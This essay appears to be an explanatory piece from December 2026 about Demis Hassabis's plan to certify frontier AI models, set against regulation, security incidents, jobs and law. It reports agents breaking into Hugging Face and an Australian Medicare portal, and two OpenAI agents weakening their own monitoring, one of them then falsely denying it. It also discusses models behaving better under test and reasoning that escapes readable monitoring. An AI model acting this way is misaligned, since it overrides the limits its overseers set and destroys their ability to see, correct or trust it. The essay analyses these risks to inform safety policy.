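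Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and salaries that could attract top researchers. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board, and suggested appointing winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He had briefed the Trump administration, European officials and other laboratory leaders, and said the responses were positive. He wanted the body running before the end of the year, but in Dublin, with eleven weeks left, he still described certification as something the world needed to "build up".

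The best argument for his plan is how the US government handled new models without it. In June 2026 the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, and neither side had an established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, and released it to the public after testing with the Commerce Department. The government had preferred to leave AI alone, but it intervened once it was alarmed. An established test with a known length would probably have been safer and easier on the companies.

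### Who would do the testing

Hassabis models his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees it and must approve its rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a government agency that can ground unsafe aircraft.

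Both kinds of regulator have failed before. FINRA and the SEC examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage and missed his fraud. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months. In each case the regulator depended heavily on what the company chose to show it. An AI regulator of either kind would have the same problem, since the developers know their models best and employ most of the people who can test them. Secret tests and a well-paid staff would probably matter more to its independence than its legal form.

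FINRA's power also comes from a law that requires most brokers to join. The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan could start without an act of Congress, but the compulsory stage would almost certainly need one to be legally secure. His claim that this "formalisation could quickly follow" is optimistic. A coordinated slowdown would also need legal protection, because competitors who agree to hold back products can break antitrust law.

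### What a 30-day test could miss

"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so under the essay's wording a laboratory could hand over a model three days before launch and still comply. Even a full month is short for finding rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 runs. Testers would have a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour in 10,000 runs, and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. If the model handled 100 million requests a day, the behaviour would occur about 10,000 times a day. Testers can improve their chances by looking where they expect trouble, but a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use.

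Tests will also become outdated quickly. If the length of the tasks agents can complete keeps doubling every 129 days, as METR measured, it will grow by 63% between quarterly updates.

A more serious gap is that the compulsory test would apply only to models awaiting release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check before release would have come too late. Laboratories also use their strongest models for their own research, sometimes for months before releasing them. Hassabis wants frontier laboratories to have strong internal cybersecurity and to vet key staff, but his essay lists these as practices to "encourage". A law based on his plan would need to cover models as soon as a company starts using them internally.

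The United States could bar a foreign model that failed the test from its market, but it couldn't stop people elsewhere from downloading it. Hassabis hopes that other countries will build shared standards from the American ones. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book on Google DeepMind, expects Europe to have to follow the American lead and discusses how to raise safety with China. Without China's participation, the plan would do little about the open models Hassabis warned of, because Chinese laboratories make the best ones.

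### The DeepMind Institute

On 16 September 2026, researchers from Google and Google DeepMind launched a platform for essays about a world with AGI. Shane Legg is its managing editor and leads it with Hassabis and James Manyika. Curi (2026) reports in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that the platform aims to make academic research accessible to the public and to show a range of views. The three founders wrote that contributors "will not always agree" and would probably change their minds as evidence came in.

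The DeepMind Institute opened with its founders' introduction and four essays, including Hassabis's July proposal. In another, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas evaluate eleven policies for managing economic disruption from AI. Stephen Cave draws on twentieth-century upheavals to argue for cautious utopianism. In *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, Constantin (2026) highlights the question of how to give everyone a stake in AI-driven growth.

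The most technical essay, by the DeepMind safety researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, is about a safeguard that developers could soon lose. People or other programs can check for signs of deception in the steps that reasoning models write out. Models write out these steps partly because a standard model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a calculation too long for those layers has to continue in the text. Newer designs can loop inside the network and do much more of the work without writing anything down.

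According to InternetUA, Shah and Dragan argue that this loss of visibility is avoidable. Regulators or developers could cap a model's "opaque serial depth", the amount of step-by-step computation it can do without leaving a readable trace. Alternatively, developers could be required to show that a less transparent model is just as easy to monitor. Either rule would be easier to introduce before the new designs became standard, because a company that had already built products on them would have a strong reason to resist.

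The institute says its essays are not Google's official view, so its authors can disagree with the company, which is free to ignore them. So far, the institute's practical value lies in proposals like Shah and Dragan's, which are specific enough for a regulator to adopt or reject.

### "Wrong regulation is worse than no regulation"

In the October profile, Hassabis said "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Kanchwala adds that Hassabis argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better, and finds this hard to reconcile with his warning in Dublin.

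The two are easier to reconcile if "wrong regulation" means detailed rules that a legislature fixes too early. At Stanford, according to McDowell, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among laboratories and asked for "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed" enough to keep up. In Dublin he wanted certification that was proportionate to the risks and could change quickly with the technology. His July plan similarly starts with voluntary tests and would make them a legal requirement once they work. He has continued to support regulation since the profile. On 1 December he reposted remarks by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called AI regulation and governance very important, according to 新浪网's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

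Some AI rules have aged badly. In 2023 the US government required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the European Union chose 10²⁵ as a sign of high risk. Reasoning models then began to gain ability by doing more computation while answering, which a threshold based on training computation does not capture well. Hassabis's benchmark thresholds would avoid this problem because they measure what a model can do.

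A rule could also do harm. Suppose a regulator fined a company whenever a model's written reasoning contained a plan to deceive. The company could avoid the fines by training the model to stop writing such plans, but the model might still make them where nobody could read them. The regulator would then have lost its best warning sign.

As a general claim, though, Hassabis's sentence is too strong. A seriously flawed test that caught only half of all dangerous models would still be better than none, unless a certificate made people careless. A bad testing rule is also easier to correct than the release of a dangerous model, because Congress can amend the rule, though slowly, but nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it.

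Even on a charitable reading, there is some conflict between Hassabis's position and his timeline. In his essay, he complained that advances were "outpacing our understanding of the technology". If rules have to wait for understanding, and understanding is falling behind, the wait will grow longer as the danger increases. He could resolve this by naming a date when provisional tests would become compulsory, whether or not everyone was satisfied with them. To fit his forecast, that date would have to be well before October 2028.

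### Replies from the press, industry and the public

Journalists who covered the October forecast mostly focused on the date, but Dobler (2026), in *Hassabis rückt seine AGI-Prognose auf zwei bis drei Jahre vor*, told German businesses which deadlines they faced under the EU's AI Act. The law doesn't depend on AGI, so companies have the same duties whether or not Hassabis is right.

The July essay drew more comment on its tone. In TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*, Eric Hal Schwartz noticed "a tinge of nervousness to the purple prose" and compared the mood to Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. He was struck that one of AI's biggest optimists was now asking for guardrails.

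Hassabis has some prominent allies. Mallaby wants regulation as soon as possible. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Dublin summit that 2026 had been a "sobering year" and that parts of the industry had to get over their aversion to regulation, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). Smith also wants AI systems to have "safety brakes" that let people slow or shut them down, especially where they control critical infrastructure. More than 400 scientists signed a letter calling for restrictions on advanced AI. Hassabis supports an international standards body but did not sign the letter, according to InternetUA, which does not give a reason.

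Critics often dismiss warnings like his as publicity, because a company that calls its technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Hassabis has given these critics some support by admitting that he chose "provocative" words and by telling Axios that the "frontier" label in his plan would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". Compulsory tests could also favour large companies that can afford to comply, though his exemption for weaker models limits this advantage.

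But publicity is a poor explanation for the plan as a whole, because the plan would let outsiders delay Gemini, which was already late in July, and coordinate a slowdown that included Google. Hassabis's warnings also depend on evidence from other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins themselves, and neither gained much from the embarrassment.

Representative polls show that many Americans share his unease, though the two best-known ones date from 2025. Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 adults that June. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Neither poll covered the prospect of AGI within three years, and both came before the agent break-ins,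 so opinion may have shifted. Comments under news stories aren't a reliable measure of current opinion, because people with strong feelings write most of them.

### Safety testing in December 2026

The leading laboratories test their own models and publish some of the results, and outside groups such as METR get limited access. The US government tested GPT-5.6 before its release, but whether it tests a model has depended on negotiation.

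Some laboratory staff doubt that this is enough. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had internal models that were far more capable than their public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, and others wanted training to stop. Axios did not survey the staff, so "many" could mean a small share of either company. But these people have seen the models, and their worry matters for Hassabis's plan because a test before release never takes place if a company keeps a model for internal use. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

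Six days later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

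Anthropic's six-week training delay is the clearest case so far of a leading laboratory slowing down voluntarily, but the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and its competitors have not stopped. A single company can use that time to improve its own safeguards, but it can't give governments the same amount of extra time to prepare.

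### Security

Security is improving under pressure, but there have been some bad failures. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If AI companies can take three months to report a minor breach, governments can't count on hearing about a major one in time to limit the damage. A legal deadline for reporting breaches would be simple to write and easy to check.

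OpenAI also disclosed in October that two of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. One then falsely denied doing so. The company had no satisfying explanation. Such a failure is more worrying than an ordinary break-in, because people rely on monitoring to discover other failures.

The response to new weaknesses in cryptography went better. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical flaws in some of the methods that protect internet traffic. The companies told the US government first and kept the details secret. The flaws don't affect a newer set of US standards, which cryptographers had developed years earlier to resist quantum computers. Organizations can therefore switch to those standards, and both companies plan to finish doing so in the first half of 2027. However, many organizations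 have yet to switch, and disclosure depended on the two companies choosing to report the flaws.

### Jobs and income

AI has not caused mass unemployment, and researchers disagree about how much it has hurt young workers. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found a larger fall in permanent hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but no clear fall in the total number of jobs. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring.

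Existing safety nets suit people who will soon find similar work. In most American states, unemployment benefits last at most 26 weeks, which is far too short for someone whose whole occupation is shrinking. A government would need time to design, pass and fund anything longer.

Giving everyone a stake in AI-driven growth would also take more than a small tax. Suppose AI raised the United States' annual output of about $30 trillion by a tenth, and the government collected a fifth of the gain. That would be $600 billion a year, or about $2,200 for each of some 270 million adults. Most households would welcome the money, but it wouldn't replace anyone's salary. Hassabis presumably has far larger gains in mind, since he expects AI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, but a government can't distribute those gains until they occur.

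Jacobs and Imas's eleven policies begin to address this problem. A government could now pass a law that automatically extends benefits when employment in exposed occupations falls by a set amount. Such a law would cost little if Hassabis were wrong about the date.

### Law

The European Union has gone furthest towards binding rules. 刘 reports that its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October for information about models that had escaped their tests and entered real systems. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its September rate of $65 billion a year. Michael McGrath, a European commissioner, told the Dublin summit that the EU could not do the job alone because AI "does not respect any borders".

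California passed a law in 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Transformer judged that strong federal AI legislation had become much more likely as a result. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. Democrats take control in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer also found that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so members of Congress may not feel much pressure to hurry.

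The timetable is tight even if all goes well. If Congress passed a testing law at the end of 2027 and officials took a year to write the rules, they would apply from the end of 2028, after the start of Hassabis's range for AGI and almost a year after the date he gave for dangerous open-source models. The strongest practical reason to start with his voluntary stage is that a standards body that began work in early 2027 could have its tests ready by the time the law took effect.

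### Slowing down, building resilience or waiting

Some people think testing before release is too weak a response. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to block further development of the most advanced models. They cited company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The argument is awkward for Hassabis because he wrote in July that humanity could manage the technical risks "only if we give ourselves the time and space" and that it was not doing so. He proposes instead that a standards body coordinate a slowdown if the danger were great enough. A court order against five American companies would leave Chinese laboratories free to continue, but the slowdown he proposes would also need their cooperation.

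Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Society would make attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, rather than try to keep every dangerous model off the market. For example, companies that make DNA to order could check every request for sequences from dangerous viruses. This check works against a person using any model, including an open one that was never submitted to a standards body. It would be less effective against a system better than the defenders at finding gaps, as an AGI by Hassabis's definition might be.

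The case for waiting is strongest if AGI is decades away, because lawmakers could learn from smaller accidents and would be less likely to regulate the wrong thing. It is weak if Hassabis is right, because a country that waited until 2028 to start regulating would probably have no working rules when AGI arrived. Reporting deadlines, better monitoring and DNA checks would be worth having on either timeline. The value of a long halt depends much more on the date. If AGI was not coming until 2050, a halt would delay useful drugs and software for years to avert a danger that was still far off.
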